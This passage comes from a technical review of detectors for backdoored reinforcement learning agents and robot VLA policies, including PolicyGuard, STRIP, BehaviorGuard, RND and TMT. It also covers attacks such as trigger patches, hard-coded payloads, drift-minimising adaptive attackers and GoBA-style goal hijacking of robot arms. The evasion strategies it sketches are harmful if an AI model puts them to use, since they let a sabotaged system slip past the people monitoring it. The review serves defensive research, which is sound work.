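| *PolicyCleanse* | – | 0.718 | – | 0.503 |

Against trained backdoors, STRIP did better than PolicyGuard in all three Atari games, but it needs to query the agent and see its action probabilities. SHINE was slightly ahead of PolicyGuard in the ants' race, by 0.781 to 0.766. It had the advantage of seeing complete episodes, but Guo and Huang gave it data from a clean environment instead of the poisoned episodes it was designed for, so the comparison may understate its performance.

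The AUROC of 0.766 for the ants' race is uncertain, because Guo and Huang report a higher one in a separate test. That test varied the trigger length from 5 to 20 steps, and the AUROC for the race was above 0.85 at every length.

A strength of the test is that it required PolicyGuard to detect backdoor activations early. Half of the 10,000 test steps were triggered, and all of those came from the first four steps after an activation began. Guo and Huang found that an agent usually needs at least seven bad steps in a row to fail in the Atari games, and at least ten in the contests, so PolicyGuard was not just recognising agents that had already lost.

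PolicyGuard may still have been detecting the trigger instead of the behaviour, because its input includes observations as well as actions, and the patch is part of the observation. In the contests, the triggering opponent made random movements, which are also unfamiliar. Showing the trigger to a clean agent would be a useful control. If the score rose just as much, PolicyGuard would be detecting unfamiliar surroundings. Guo and Huang's main comparison does not include this control.

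The timing of the triggers is another problem. The trigger had a 20% chance of appearing at each step and then stayed until the game ended. At that rate, about 89% of activations would begin within ten steps, so nearly all the triggered examples come from the opening of a game, while Guo and Huang drew the benign ones at random from episodes of up to 200 steps. If scores vary with elapsed time, this mismatch could raise or lower the AUROC for reasons unrelated to backdoors. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of eight anomaly detectors, avoids the problem by comparing anomalies with normal behaviour at matching times.

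All seven games also used conspicuous payloads, either one forced action or a rapid loss, so the results say little about subtler ones.

### Why hard-coding defeats some detectors and not others

In the hard-coded tests, Guo and Huang gave a clean agent a separate failing policy and an explicit rule for switching to it. The scores of every method that depends on searching for triggers or altering inputs fell to about 0.5, while those of PolicyGuard and SHINE improved slightly.

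Guo and Huang attribute the failures to the backdoor bypassing the policy's learned parameters. That may account for Neural Cleanse and its relatives, but STRIP and SCALE-UP do not search through parameters. The more likely reason is that the rule responds only to an exact match. A trained network often reacts to inputs that resemble the trigger, as Ashcraft and colleagues found with their coloured walls, and a search can follow these partial reactions towards the real trigger. An exact rule gives the search no partial reactions to follow. Blending or brightening the screen also changes the patch, so the rule stops firing and the decision changes, just as it would for a normal input. If this explanation is right, STRIP should work again on a hard-coded rule that tolerates small changes in the patch.

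PolicyGuard is unaffected by whether the agent is a trained network or an explicit rule, because it scores only the log and both can produce identical logs. The same is true of any detector that uses only trajectories. The small rise from 0.856 to 0.868 means that the trained and hard-coded agents behaved slightly differently.

For the main results, Guo and Huang took test steps from both benign and backdoored policies, so PolicyGuard might have been detecting general differences between two networks. The hard-coded test also helps to rule this out, because a hard-coded agent follows the clean policy exactly until the trigger appears, so any difference comes from the activation.

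### What the theorems assume

Guo and Huang support their experiments with two theoretical results. One is that the posterior variance of a benign step shrinks to zero as clean data accumulate, as in the top row of the junction example. But the proof is for a Gaussian process that keeps all its data, while PolicyGuard uses a fixed number of inducing points. A benign step away from all of these points retains some variance however many episodes the defender records.

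The other result, Theorem 3.3, is that triggered steps have higher expected scores than benign ones. The appendix adds the condition that the summary of a triggered step must lie farther from its nearest inducing point than the summary of a benign step does, by some margin. Since the score essentially measures distance from the inducing points, this assumes most of what the theorem is meant to prove. A payload made of familiar behaviour would not meet the condition.

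Even with the condition, the proof has gaps. It assumes that the triggered step is farther from every inducing point, not only the nearest. It also infers higher variance from the fact that a certain matrix is positive definite, which does not follow. Suppose γ is 1 and there are two inducing points, at (0, 0) and (0.5, 0). A benign step at (0.25, 1) is 1.03 away from both. A triggered step at (−1.1, 0) is farther from both, at distances of 1.1 and 1.6, but its variance is lower, at 0.51 compared with 0.63. These figures leave out a term for uncertainty about the values at the inducing points. The triggered variance is lower because the step lies on the line through the two points, which together provide more information about positions along that line than about positions beside it.

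The theorem therefore gives no independent reason to expect PolicyGuard to work on a new kind of backdoor. The evidence for it is experimental.

### Noise and attackers who know the detector

Guo and Huang also added random noise to the states. PolicyGuard tolerated noise of magnitude up to about 0.2, but its performance dropped sharply beyond that. The noise affected its performance less in the Atari games than in the contests.

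In the next experiments, the attacker had access to PolicyGuard's model in two contests, the humanoid race and You Shall Not Pass. The attacker built a payload by adding noise to the agent's normal actions and adjusting it to keep PolicyGuard's score at the benign level. The agent did not learn the backdoor when up to 40% of the training data was poisoned. When more was poisoned, the backdoor worked, but the agent's normal play suffered and PolicyGuard's scores for it rose well above the benign level. In a test on Breakout, the attacker designed the patch to keep the score low, but an updated PolicyGuard still had an AUROC of 0.837.

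Guo and Huang's conclusion that PolicyGuard prevents adaptive attacks in practice is too strong. Noisy versions of normal actions are only one kind of payload, and apparently a hard one for an agent to learn. Liu and colleagues' agents learned to pause for four steps, which normal agents also do occasionally. A payload chosen from the agent's normal behaviour would be a more serious test.

### False alarms when activations are rare

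Guo and Huang report detection and false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold for one attack, Q-Incept. In Pong, PolicyGuard flagged 75.3% of triggered steps and 10.1% of benign ones. In Breakout, it flagged 79.6% and 9.7%, respectively.

Half of the test data was triggered, but a real agent might encounter its trigger very rarely. If one step in 1,000 were triggered, then in a million steps of Pong, PolicyGuard would flag 753 of the 1,000 triggered steps and about 100,900 benign ones, so only about 0.7% of its alarms would be real. A benign episode of 200 steps would cause about 20 false alarms. In a summary for general readers, Guo and Huang write that PolicyGuard rarely raises false alarms during normal operation, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

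A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the Pong figures limit how many activations it could still catch. The AUROC is the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate across all thresholds. If a higher score always means that a trigger is more likely, this curve never gets steeper as the false-alarm rate rises, and any such curve through the published point has an area of at least 0.826. PolicyGuard's AUROC for this attack is only slightly higher, at 0.843, so the detection rate cannot be above about a third when the false-alarm rate is close to zero.

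### Pooling alarms over time

When a payload runs for several steps, the detector has several chances to catch it. Suppose a monitor raises the alarm only if PolicyGuard flags at least three of four successive steps. If the steps were independent, the monitor would catch 74% of triggered four-step stretches in Pong and raise a false alarm on 0.4% of benign ones. With one stretch in 1,000 triggered, about 16% of alarms would be real, compared with 0.7% if the monitor raised an alarm for every flagged step.

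The owner could also feed the flags into a CUSUM rule. If the rule allows one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the more precise formulas for detection delay give an average of about seven steps, assuming that PolicyGuard keeps flagging triggered steps at the same rate. At one false alarm per million steps, the average delay is about eleven. Guo and Huang's Atari agents can fail after as few as seven bad steps, so a pooled alarm might come just as the agent loses the game.

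These calculations are optimistic because successive scores are not independent. PolicyGuard's recurrent network carries its summary from one step to the next, so one odd event in normal play could raise the scores for some time. In the extreme case, where four successive steps are always flagged together or not at all, pooling would leave the share of alarms that are real at 0.7%. Guo and Huang do not report how their false alarms cluster.

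An owner can deal with the clustering of false alarms without knowing anything about the backdoor. Nasvytis and colleagues ran DEXTER+C on normal episodes they had set aside, recorded the highest accumulated score in each, and set the threshold so that only 1% of those episodes exceeded it. The same procedure would work for PolicyGuard, since runs of false alarms in the normal episodes would raise the threshold. It would limit false alarms to about one episode in a hundred, provided that later conditions resemble the recorded ones. Detection would take longer, and only tests with backdoored agents could show how much longer.

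Pooling also works better when the pooled evidence is more informative. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) compares monitors that accumulate step-by-step evidence that an environment no longer matches its model. In 25 gridworld cases, a monitor that used the agent's coordinates detected nearly twice as many mismatches as a similar monitor without them. When both detected a mismatch, the one with coordinates was faster 92% of the time. These mismatches were changes in the environment, not backdoors. The equivalent for PolicyGuard would be to accumulate each step's score, which distinguishes a slightly unusual step from a very strange one, instead of reducing it to a yes or no.

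## Experiments with detectors that also read action probabilities

PolicyGuard works from the actions an agent took. An observer needs far less data if the log also holds the probability of every available action. For example, an observer who sees only actions needs thousands of junction passes to distinguish a robot that turns left 11% of the time from one that turns left 10% of the time. If the log includes probabilities, the observer can read the 0.11 from a single pass and only needs to know what a clean robot's probability would be in the same situation.

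Reading action probabilities helps most when the agent always takes its most probable action, as the agents in *BehaviorGuard* do. Suppose one policy gives three actions the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and another gives them (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Both take the first action, so a detector that sees only actions can't tell them apart at this step, however often it recurs. But probabilities don't help detect a dormant backdoor if the backdoored and clean policies are identical until the trigger appears, because their probabilities are also identical until then.

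Logs from deployed agents often lack action probabilities. A robot's motors need only the chosen action, so the software doesn't have to store the probabilities. A vendor also has a reason to withhold them, since a customer with enough recorded probabilities could train a good copy of the policy. Some agents have no probabilities to record, because they estimate how much reward each action will bring and take the one with the highest estimate.

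### STRIP needs probabilities and queries

STRIP did well against trained backdoors in Guo and Huang's tests and failed against hard-coded ones. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, designed it for image classifiers. They blend a suspect image with N other images, run the blends through the classifier, and compute the average entropy of its outputs:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

Here yₙᵢ is the probability the classifier gives to class i for blend n. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many classes and close to zero when one class has nearly all of it. Blending usually produces high entropy, but a strong trigger survives the blending and keeps the probability of the attacker's class close to 1. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of clean images, STRIP caught every triggered image in four of five tests and missed 1.85% in the other.

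Gao and colleagues describe H as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula measures the uncertainty within each prediction. An agent that chose a different action for each blended screen, each time with near certainty, would have an entropy near zero and look triggered. STRIP may also miss triggers that work only in some situations. If a yellow patch affects the warehouse robot only at one junction, blending in another scene may hide the junction and stop the payload. Gao and colleagues built a classifier with such a trigger and concluded that STRIP appears ineffective against it unless the defender has triggered examples to study.

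### How BehaviorGuard scores a run

BehaviorGuard reads the probabilities without altering the agent's inputs. The defender first collects clean runs and computes, for each action k, the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of its probability. The *drift score* at step t is then

Dₜ = ½ Σₖ [(pₜₖ − μₖ) / (σₖ + ε)]²

where pₜₖ is the observed probability of action k and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Take observed probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), clean means of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and standard deviations of 0.1. The three probabilities are 3, 2 and 1 standard deviations from their means, so the score is ½ × (9 + 4 + 1) = 7. Clean steps with three actions average about 1.5.

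An observer who knows only that the chosen action had probability 0.8 can work out that the score is between 6.75 and 9, but not its exact value.

The means are taken over the whole task and don't depend on the state, so an unusual but harmless situation can raise the drift score as much as a payload does. Suppose a clean robot spends 95% of its steps in aisles, where its probabilities of going straight, left and right are (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), and 5% at junctions, where they are (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Its drift score is then 28.5 at every junction step and 0.08 at every aisle step. If a payload makes the robot drive straight through a junction with its usual aisle probabilities, the score at that step is also 0.08, so the detector rates the sabotaged step as more normal than a correct turn.

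Yu and colleagues add a second statistic, the tail share, which is the share of steps with a rare drift score. They measure rarity with *kernel density estimation*, which places a small smooth bump at each recorded score and adds up the bumps, so that crowded values get a high density. A score counts as rare if its density falls below a cut-off. In the supplement's pseudocode for several agents, the bumps are placed at scores from the run under test. A payload that ran for most of an episode would therefore make its own scores common and keep the tail share low. The average drift should catch that case, while the tail share is better suited to short bursts.

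Yu and colleagues combine the two by expressing each as a number of standard deviations from its clean average and taking a weighted sum. The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of clean scores, so about one clean run in twenty would exceed it. For agents that play against each other, they add a third term, the average change in density from one step to the next, because an opponent's behaviour also shifts the agent's probabilities.

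### Detection results

Yu and colleagues tested BehaviorGuard on four Atari games with TrojDRL's patches, on three of the walking-body contests from *BACKDOORL*, and on cooperative tasks where the trigger was a texture. In the Atari games, AUC was above 0.90. For the contests, the supplement compares 1,000 clean episodes with 1,000 triggered ones:

| Contest | AUC | AUC without the third term | Triggered episodes flagged at 1% false alarms | The same, without the third term |
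|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.98 | 0.84 | 92% | 52% |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 88% | 45% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 0.97 | 0.82 | 90% | 50% |

If one episode in 1,000 were triggered, a detector that caught 90% of triggered episodes and falsely flagged 1% of the others would be right in about 8% of its alarms. PolicyGuard's figure in Pong was much lower, at 0.7%, but it had to judge single steps soon after an activation began, whereas a detector that scores a finished episode can use everything that followed, including the agent's defeat.

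The contests also raise a technical doubt because their agents have continuous controls, while the pseudocode sums over a finite list of actions. Yu and colleagues leave continuous-action policies to future work in their conclusion.

### Recovered scores are not detection rates

BehaviorGuard also tries to stop the payload. When the drift score has been too high for five steps in a row, it replaces the agent's action with a reference action half the time. In the pseudocode, the step number determines which action is taken from a stored sequence, so the replacement doesn't depend on the state either. Since Guo and Huang's Atari agents could fail after seven bad steps, BehaviorGuard may have only a couple of steps to act.

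Yu and colleagues report how well this works as a *mitigation rate*, the share of the lost performance that a defence restores:

mitigation rate = (defended score − triggered score) / (clean score − triggered score)

In Breakout, the clean score was 445.3, the triggered score 33.1 and the score with BehaviorGuard 517.8, which gives a rate of 1.18. The table shows average rates for BehaviorGuard, SHINE and *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a method for finding and removing backdoors in a finished policy:

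| Attack | BehaviorGuard | SHINE | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.054 | 1.074 | 0.883 |
| Reward-constrained | 1.090 | 0.722 | 0.641 |
| Sequential, one agent | 0.981 | 0.875 | 0.737 |
| Sequential, cooperating agents | 0.953 | 0.840 | 0.817 |

The reward-constrained attack, like Q-Incept, limits its falsified training rewards, so methods that look for odd rewards have less to detect. In the single-agent sequential attack, a patch appears in each of the four corners of the screen over four steps, and then the payload starts. BehaviorGuard had the highest rate against the reward-constrained attack and both sequential attacks, which Yu and colleagues attribute to SHINE and BIRD struggling to identify the triggers. SHINE did slightly better than BehaviorGuard against normal attacks, but SHINE's average excludes Seaquest and BIRD's excludes Pong.

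A high mitigation rate doesn't require any detection. Retraining the agent restored its Space Invaders score from 114.1 to 752.0, a rate of 1.05, without identifying any triggered steps. Even a perfect detector would have a rate of zero if the correction that followed it didn't work.

Rates above 1 also need explaining, since undoing a backdoor should only return an agent to normal. Yu and colleagues attribute the excess to regularization, a general smoothing effect. But in Breakout, the guarded agent scored 517.8 with triggers and 465.2 without them. If the reported spreads are across the 1,000 episodes, that gap is about ten standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. Something in the guard or the test conditions must have raised scores for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

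The choice of tail quantile may have slightly raised the headline Atari scores. The supplement reports results for four quantile values, and the headline score for each game equals the best of the four. Using the worst value would have lowered the scores by 1% to 5%.

### Drift without a trigger

Yu and colleagues write that backdoored policies shift their action probabilities even when no trigger is present. This is a stronger claim than being able to detect when a backdoor activates. If it holds generally, an observer with access to the probabilities could find a backdoor before it is ever activated.

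The claim is in tension with their own definition, in which a backdoored policy is nearly identical to a clean one on ordinary inputs. Both can be true only if the drift is small enough to count as "nearly identical" but larger than the differences among clean policies. Some drift is plausible, because poisoned training rewards the attacker's action on stamped frames and the network uses many of the same weights for unstamped ones. The action may therefore become a little more probable on all frames.

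The contest results can't show whether backdoored policies are detectable when the trigger is absent, because the episodes to be detected all contained it. A proper test would compare backdoored policies run without the trigger against clean policies that were not used to set the baseline.

The choice of baseline policies is therefore crucial. The pseudocode takes the clean means and standard deviations as given, without specifying which networks produced them. Yu and colleagues write that they evaluated multiple clean and backdoored policies for each task. In the supplement, the clean Breakout score is 445.3 ± 125.2 for all three patch sizes and all three types of attack. Separately trained backdoored agents would be very unlikely to produce identical scores, so this figure probably comes from one clean policy or a fixed set of them. The drift baseline may have the same origin, but the game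 scores can't confirm it.

If the baseline came from the suspect agent's own trigger-free runs, it would include any permanent drift, so BehaviorGuard could detect only backdoor activations. If it came from a single clean network, other clean networks could look backdoored. For example, suppose that network's average drift per episode is 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between episodes, and a second clean network averages 1.6 with the same standard deviation. A threshold on average drift that flags 5% of the first network's episodes would flag about 64% of the second's. Measuring how much drift is normal therefore requires a baseline that covers many independent training runs.

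Ordinary training runs produce agents that differ a good deal. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained ten agents per game and method, changing only the random seed, and played 100 games with each. Their games included Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders, three of the four that Yu and colleagues used. In one set of Space Invaders agents, the pooled scores formed two separate clusters. These results are scores, but agents that score so differently in the same game are unlikely to have the same action probabilities.

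*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) found that in a typical Atari run with DQN, a common training method, a single network update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. Two snapshots of the same backdoor-free agent, taken one update apart, can therefore often prefer different actions. Many of these changes could be switches between actions the agent rates almost equally, which would barely alter their probabilities.

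There is also evidence that clean policies can agree closely. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks, each with a different random seed, to imitate the same expert in a simulated taxi. The networks fell into ten groups by behaviour, and the 82 that always finished their five jobs behaved identically. But all 100 learned from the same complete set of correct answers, whereas reinforcement learning agents generate their own experience. Two networks can also choose the same action with quite different probabilities.

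A few training runs aren't enough to separate a backdoor's effect from this variation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites Agarwal and colleagues' analysis of a standard Atari benchmark, in which comparisons based on five runs per game showed a spurious improvement more than half the time. In *Why2Speak* (2026), with three runs for each of two reward schemes, a measure of the agents' behaviour varied more between runs than between schemes.

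Some backdoors need not cause the drift that Yu and colleagues describe. A hard-coded rule, for example, leaves the normal policy untouched. InfrectroRL, the weight-editing attack from *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, comes close to this because its altered neurons stay almost inactive unless the trigger is present. On ordinary inputs, the edited network behaves like the original with a few neurons removed, and harmless compression can have the same effect. The edited agents kept 100% of the clean score in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. Yu and colleagues did not test this attack.

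### Changed conditions and attackers who minimise drift

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that BehaviorGuard may need a new baseline when conditions change, such as when it faces new opponents or the policy is updated. Needing a new baseline after an update weakens their claim about trigger-free drift, since it implies that a harmless update can also change the score. A customer whose vendor updates the robots every month would need new clean runs after each update, and would have to trust that the new policy was clean during those runs.

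Policies that behaved identically can also diverge under new conditions. Gross and colleagues tested five of their identically behaving taxi policies, none of which had a backdoor, on seven jobs instead of five. Two of the policies never finished, one finished 18% of the time, one 94% and one always.

Yu and colleagues leave attackers who deliberately minimise drift to future work. Such an attacker could train the backdoored policy with a penalty for departing from a clean policy's action probabilities on untriggered inputs. To hide the payload as well, the attacker could give it action probabilities that are common elsewhere in the task, as with the robot that drives straight through a junction. The drift score doesn't take the state into account, so the attacker might not need to know the detector's weights or threshold for this second step.

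## Robot experiments on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

A robot that follows instructions will eventually receive a new instruction, and its harmless behaviour may then differ from its earlier logs as much as sabotage would. *TMT* (2026) tests how this affects detection by comparing ten existing detectors and a new one on backdoored robot policies. In one comparison, the detectors learn normal behaviour from every task, and in another, from only three tasks.

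The robots run *vision-language-action* (VLA) policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. A robot arm's action consists of seven numbers: three for moving the hand, three for rotating it and one for controlling the gripper (*BadVLA*, 2025). Many of these policies plan several actions at a time, and each plan counts as one *decision* below.

Many VLA policies learn by imitation. According to *RL²-VLA* (2026), training typically makes the actions in a large set of recorded demonstrations as probable as possible, without a reward. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) notes that learning from demonstrations exposes these policies to poisoned data, and lists OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, the two main policies in the TMT experiments, among the models at risk. Some developers now add reinforcement learning as a second stage (*ExToken*, 2026), but the results here apply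 to reinforcement learning agents mainly by analogy.

The analogy is fairly close for an outside observer, because a log of states and actions has the same form whichever method produced the policy. But the detection rates may not carry over, because there are many good ways to pick up a can, and a policy that copies human demonstrators may vary its movements more than one that maximizes a reward.

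### Three payloads

The three attacks in the comparison differ in how ordinary their payloads would look in a log.

*BadVLA* disrupts the robot's task when a trigger appears in the picture. The attacker first trains the image-processing part of the network so that pictures with the trigger produce internal values far from those of normal pictures. The attacker then freezes that part and trains the rest of the network on clean data. Because the rest is never trained on the unusual values, the arm moves incoherently when they appear. In *BadVLA*'s own tests on OpenVLA, backdoored policies completed 93% to 100% of tasks without the trigger and at most 5% with it.

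GoBA, short for "goal-oriented backdoor attack", makes the robot pursue the attacker's goal. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, recorded demonstrations in which a person steered the arm to pick up a box with a toxic warning label and put it on the right side of the work surface. They kept the original instruction, such as to put a can of soup in a basket. When these demonstrations made up 10% of the training data, a π0 policy moved the box as the attacker intended in 97.0% of episodes with the box present. OpenVLA did so in 58.4%, and in most of the remaining episodes it touched the box but didn't finish moving it. The robot reaches for, grasps and carries the wrong object using normal movements.

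*DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes a robot open its gripper in response to a trigger by changing the gripper's label from "closed" to "open" at chosen moments in the training demonstrations. With a visual trigger and 0.31% of episodes poisoned, the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds of the trigger in at least 98.67% of tests. The robot opens its gripper in every normal delivery too, but the backdoor makes it do so while it is still carrying something.

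All three experiments use simulated tasks from *LIBERO* (2023), a benchmark for robot manipulation. For its main comparison, *TMT* uses LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks, with each backdoor planted in OpenVLA-OFT. It gives the detectors benign episodes from three tasks and tests them on the other seven. The reported percentages are consistent with 350 triggered and 350 harmless episodes for each of BadVLA and GoBA, or 50 of each type per task. For DropVLA, they are consistent with 250 of each type.

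### A detector that sees only the arm

One baseline, RND, closely resembles the trajectory-only detector of earlier sections. It takes only the robot's own state as input, not the camera images, the instruction or anything inside the policy. It therefore can't detect a patch or a toxic box directly, and any alarm must be based on how the arm moved.

RND stands for "random network distillation", and *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) introduced it as a way of measuring novelty. It uses two networks. The first has fixed random weights, so it turns each state s into an arbitrary but consistent list of numbers, g(s). The second, f, learns to reproduce those numbers on the states in the reference data. The anomaly score is the error

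score(s) = ‖f(s) − g(s)‖²

The error is small for states like those in the data and usually larger for unfamiliar ones.

| RND's results | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all tasks in the reference data | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.907 |
| AUC, unfamiliar tasks | 0.448 | 0.189 | 0.592 |
| Detection rate, all tasks in the reference data | 99.2% | 85.8% | 60.0% |
| Detection rate, unfamiliar tasks | 1.4% | 0.6% | 16.8% |
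| False-alarm rate, all tasks in the reference data | 3.4% | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| False-alarm rate, unfamiliar tasks | 8.6% | 37.4% | 30.4% |

The results on familiar tasks are good evidence that a payload can show up in recorded behaviour. PolicyGuard's inputs included the trigger, so its scores may partly reflect the trigger, but RND's scores can't. Even GoBA, whose individual movements are all plausible, was easy to separate from normal operation. One likely reason is that the arm carried the box to a place where its normal tasks wouldn't take it. An attack that used a destination the robot often visits might be harder to detect.

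RND was slow, however. After the trigger, its first alarm on familiar tasks took an average of 14 decisions for BadVLA, 11 for GoBA and 26 for DropVLA. If each decision covers eight actions, as in Xu and colleagues' set-up, the shortest of these delays is about 86 actions. A gripper that opens within 0.05 seconds will have dropped its load long before the alarm.

### How a detector can do worse than guessing

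On unfamiliar tasks, RND's AUC for GoBA was 0.189, far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. At the threshold the researchers had set, RND flagged 131 of the 350 harmless episodes and 2 of the 350 triggered ones.

The AUC falls below 0.5 when harmless but unfamiliar behaviour tends to score higher than sabotage. Suppose the warehouse robot's owner has logs of trips to only three shelves, and a detector scores each trip by the farthest the robot gets, in metres, from the nearest recorded position. A harmless trip to a new shelf 20 metres from any recorded position scores 20. If a backdoor diverts the robot on its way there into a closed aisle five metres from a recorded route, the sabotaged trip scores 5. If every harmless trip scores higher than every sabotaged one, the AUC is zero.

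Something similar probably happened with GoBA. The instructed tasks varied, and many took the arm into positions that the three reference tasks had not covered. The payload replaced these tasks with nearly the same movement each time, which may have been closer to the reference data. If the scores of triggered and harmless episodes follow normal distributions with equal standard deviations, an AUC of 0.972 means that the average triggered score is 2.7 standard deviations above the average harmless score, and an AUC of 0.189 means that it is 1.2 standard deviations below.

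Reversing the score would raise the AUC of 0.189 to 0.811, but an owner would have to know when to reverse it, because doing so would lower the 0.972 on familiar tasks to 0.028. It would also lower the AUC for DropVLA on unfamiliar tasks, which is already above 0.5.

Another baseline, Deep SVDD, shows the effect of unfamiliar tasks more clearly. It learns a compact representation of normal behaviour and scores each case by its distance from the centre. For GoBA, it flagged 42.86%, or three-sevenths, of triggered episodes and the same share of harmless ones. Its detections came as soon as the trigger appeared. A detector that rejected every episode of three of the seven tasks, with or without a trigger, would produce these figures.

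Detectors of ordinary failures also do worse on unfamiliar tasks. *SAFE* (2025) argues that treating every unseen situation as a failure is too restrictive when a robot is supposed to handle new tasks. In its tests, the average AUC of an RND detector fell from 0.746 on familiar tasks to 0.660 on unfamiliar ones. This fall was much smaller than in the backdoor tests, but the conditions were easier. In the LIBERO part, the detectors learned from seven tasks and were tested on three new ones, and nobody had redirected the robots towards a single alternative goal.

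RND's failure is also partly due to how little its log contains. An observer who knew the instruction was to put soup in a basket, and saw the arm carry off a toxic box, could tell without statistics that something was wrong, but the robot's state includes neither the instruction nor the box. A log that recorded the instruction and the object in the gripper would let an observer check directly whether the robot was doing what its user had asked, even for a task with no reference data.

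### When the payload is plausible too

ReDiffuser is a robot-planning method with a built-in measure of confidence, which the researchers turned into a detector. On unfamiliar tasks, its AUC was 1.000 for BadVLA but 0.626 for GoBA, and its detection rate was 100% for BadVLA but 15% for GoBA. The researchers suggest that detectors of disrupted behaviour struggle with GoBA because the robot's behaviour remains coherent and directed at a goal.

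ReDiffuser's performance dropped sharply only when the attack had a plausible payload and the tasks were unfamiliar. Its AUC for GoBA, which has a plausible payload, was 0.979 when the reference data covered all the tasks, and its score for BadVLA was perfect even on unfamiliar tasks.

But the perfect score for BadVLA is weak evidence that backdoors can be detected from recorded behaviour. ReDiffuser raised its alarms at the same decision where the trigger appeared, before the arm had carried out any triggered action, so it must have reacted to something other than past movement, such as the white patch that served as the trigger, the policy's response to the patch or the actions the policy was about to take. *TMT* says that this baseline uses ReDiffuser's "RND confidence module" but doesn't list the module's inputs, so the comparison with RND can't separate the effect of a better method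 from that of a log that records more.

The table gives the AUC on unfamiliar tasks for ReDiffuser and several other detectors. LogpZO and FIPER are failure detectors for robots. TrustVLA (Fu, Guo et al., 2026) monitors uncertainty inside a VLA policy.

| Detector | What the score uses | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDiffuser | Confidence module, inputs not listed | 1.000 | 0.626 | 0.716 |
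| LogpZO | Robot state and encoded camera images | 0.503 | 0.138 | 0.315 |
| FIPER | Encoded observations, scored by RND | 0.000 | 0.297 | 0.955 |
| STRIP | Policy's responses to altered images | 0.770 | 0.940 | 0.749 |
| TrustVLA | Policy's internal uncertainty | 1.000 | 0.268 | 0.475 |
| TMT | Policy's internal representations | 1.000 | 0.983 | 1.000 |

Detectors with access to more information did not reliably perform better. LogpZO uses the camera images as well as data from the arm, yet it ranked GoBA episodes even lower than RND did. TrustVLA has access to the model's internal state but did well only against BadVLA, one of the two attacks that Fu and colleagues had studied when they designed it. It searches for a small region of the image that causes the abnormal internal state, and Fu and colleagues list triggers that are inseparable from the objects in the task as a boundary case.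 GoBA's trigger, a box, comes close to this case because it is also the object the robot picks up.

The weakness against GoBA also varies with the policy. When the researchers repeated the GoBA test on two other backdoored policies, ReDiffuser's AUC was 0.665 on π0.5 and 0.972 on VLA-Adapter, where it slightly outperformed TMT. FIPER's AUC rose from 0.297 on the first policy to 0.971 on π0.5. RND's AUC stayed below 0.3 on all three policies.

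### What TMT reads

Like the detectors that read a game-playing agent's activations, TMT needs internal access. A VLA policy converts its images and instruction into *tokens*, which are lists of numbers, and passes them through a stack of layers. One half of TMT learns what the incoming tokens look like in benign episodes. The other half learns how the tokens normally change between layers. If H_ℓ holds the tokens at layer ℓ, the change is

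Δ_ℓ = (H_{ℓ+1} − H_ℓ) / σ_ℓ

where σ_ℓ is the usual scale of changes at that layer. TMT predicts Δ_ℓ from H_ℓ and scores the squared error, averaged over the tokens with the largest errors. It raises an alarm if either half exceeds its threshold.

On the unfamiliar tasks, TMT detected 100% of triggered episodes for BadVLA, 83.43% for GoBA and 73.6% for DropVLA. Its false-alarm rates were 0.57%, 8.57% and 0%, respectively. In the episodes it caught, its average detection delay was 0.28 decisions for GoBA and 5.68 for DropVLA.

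TMT's AUC for DropVLA was 1.000 to three decimal places, so some threshold would have separated triggered episodes from the rest almost perfectly. TMT still missed a quarter of the triggered episodes because the researchers had to set its threshold from benign data alone. This problem was worse for STRIP, which flagged only 4% of triggered episodes for GoBA despite an AUC of 0.940.

TMT also had the advantage of using an earlier incident, which *TMT* does not describe for the baselines. Its second half monitors one pair of neighbouring layers, which it chooses after a suspicious episode on a familiar task, without needing an outside label. The other half, which reads incoming tokens, needs no earlier incident. It caught 95.4% of GoBA episodes on familiar tasks but only 0.57% on unfamiliar ones, so TMT would probably miss a backdoor's first activation if it came during an unfamiliar task.

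### The trial on a physical arm

The researchers also tried GoBA on a physical WidowX arm running π0.5. They fitted the detectors on benign episodes from two pick-and-place tasks and tested them on two others. In one demonstration, the arm was instructed to put a carrot in a pot. When the trigger, an eggplant, was in view, the arm picked up a knife instead and moved it towards the centre of the table.

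TMT and RND both detected every triggered episode and raised no false alarms, so new tasks don't always cause the reversal seen in simulation. The change of policy doesn't explain the difference, since RND's AUC with π0.5 in simulation was 0.288. More likely, the four physical tasks were so short and similar that a new one took the arm to few new positions, while the attacker's movement stood out. Five of the nine detectors in this trial had an AUC of 1.000, which suggests the test was easy.

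The experiment was also small. *TMT* gives 30 episodes per test task, and the other detectors' false-alarm rates imply that this means 30 harmless episodes for each of the two tasks. Two of those rates are 10% and 8.33%, which both correspond to whole numbers of episodes only if the total number of harmless episodes is a multiple of 60.

If the true false-alarm rate is q, the chance of no false alarms in 60 independent episodes is (1 − q)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

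q = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

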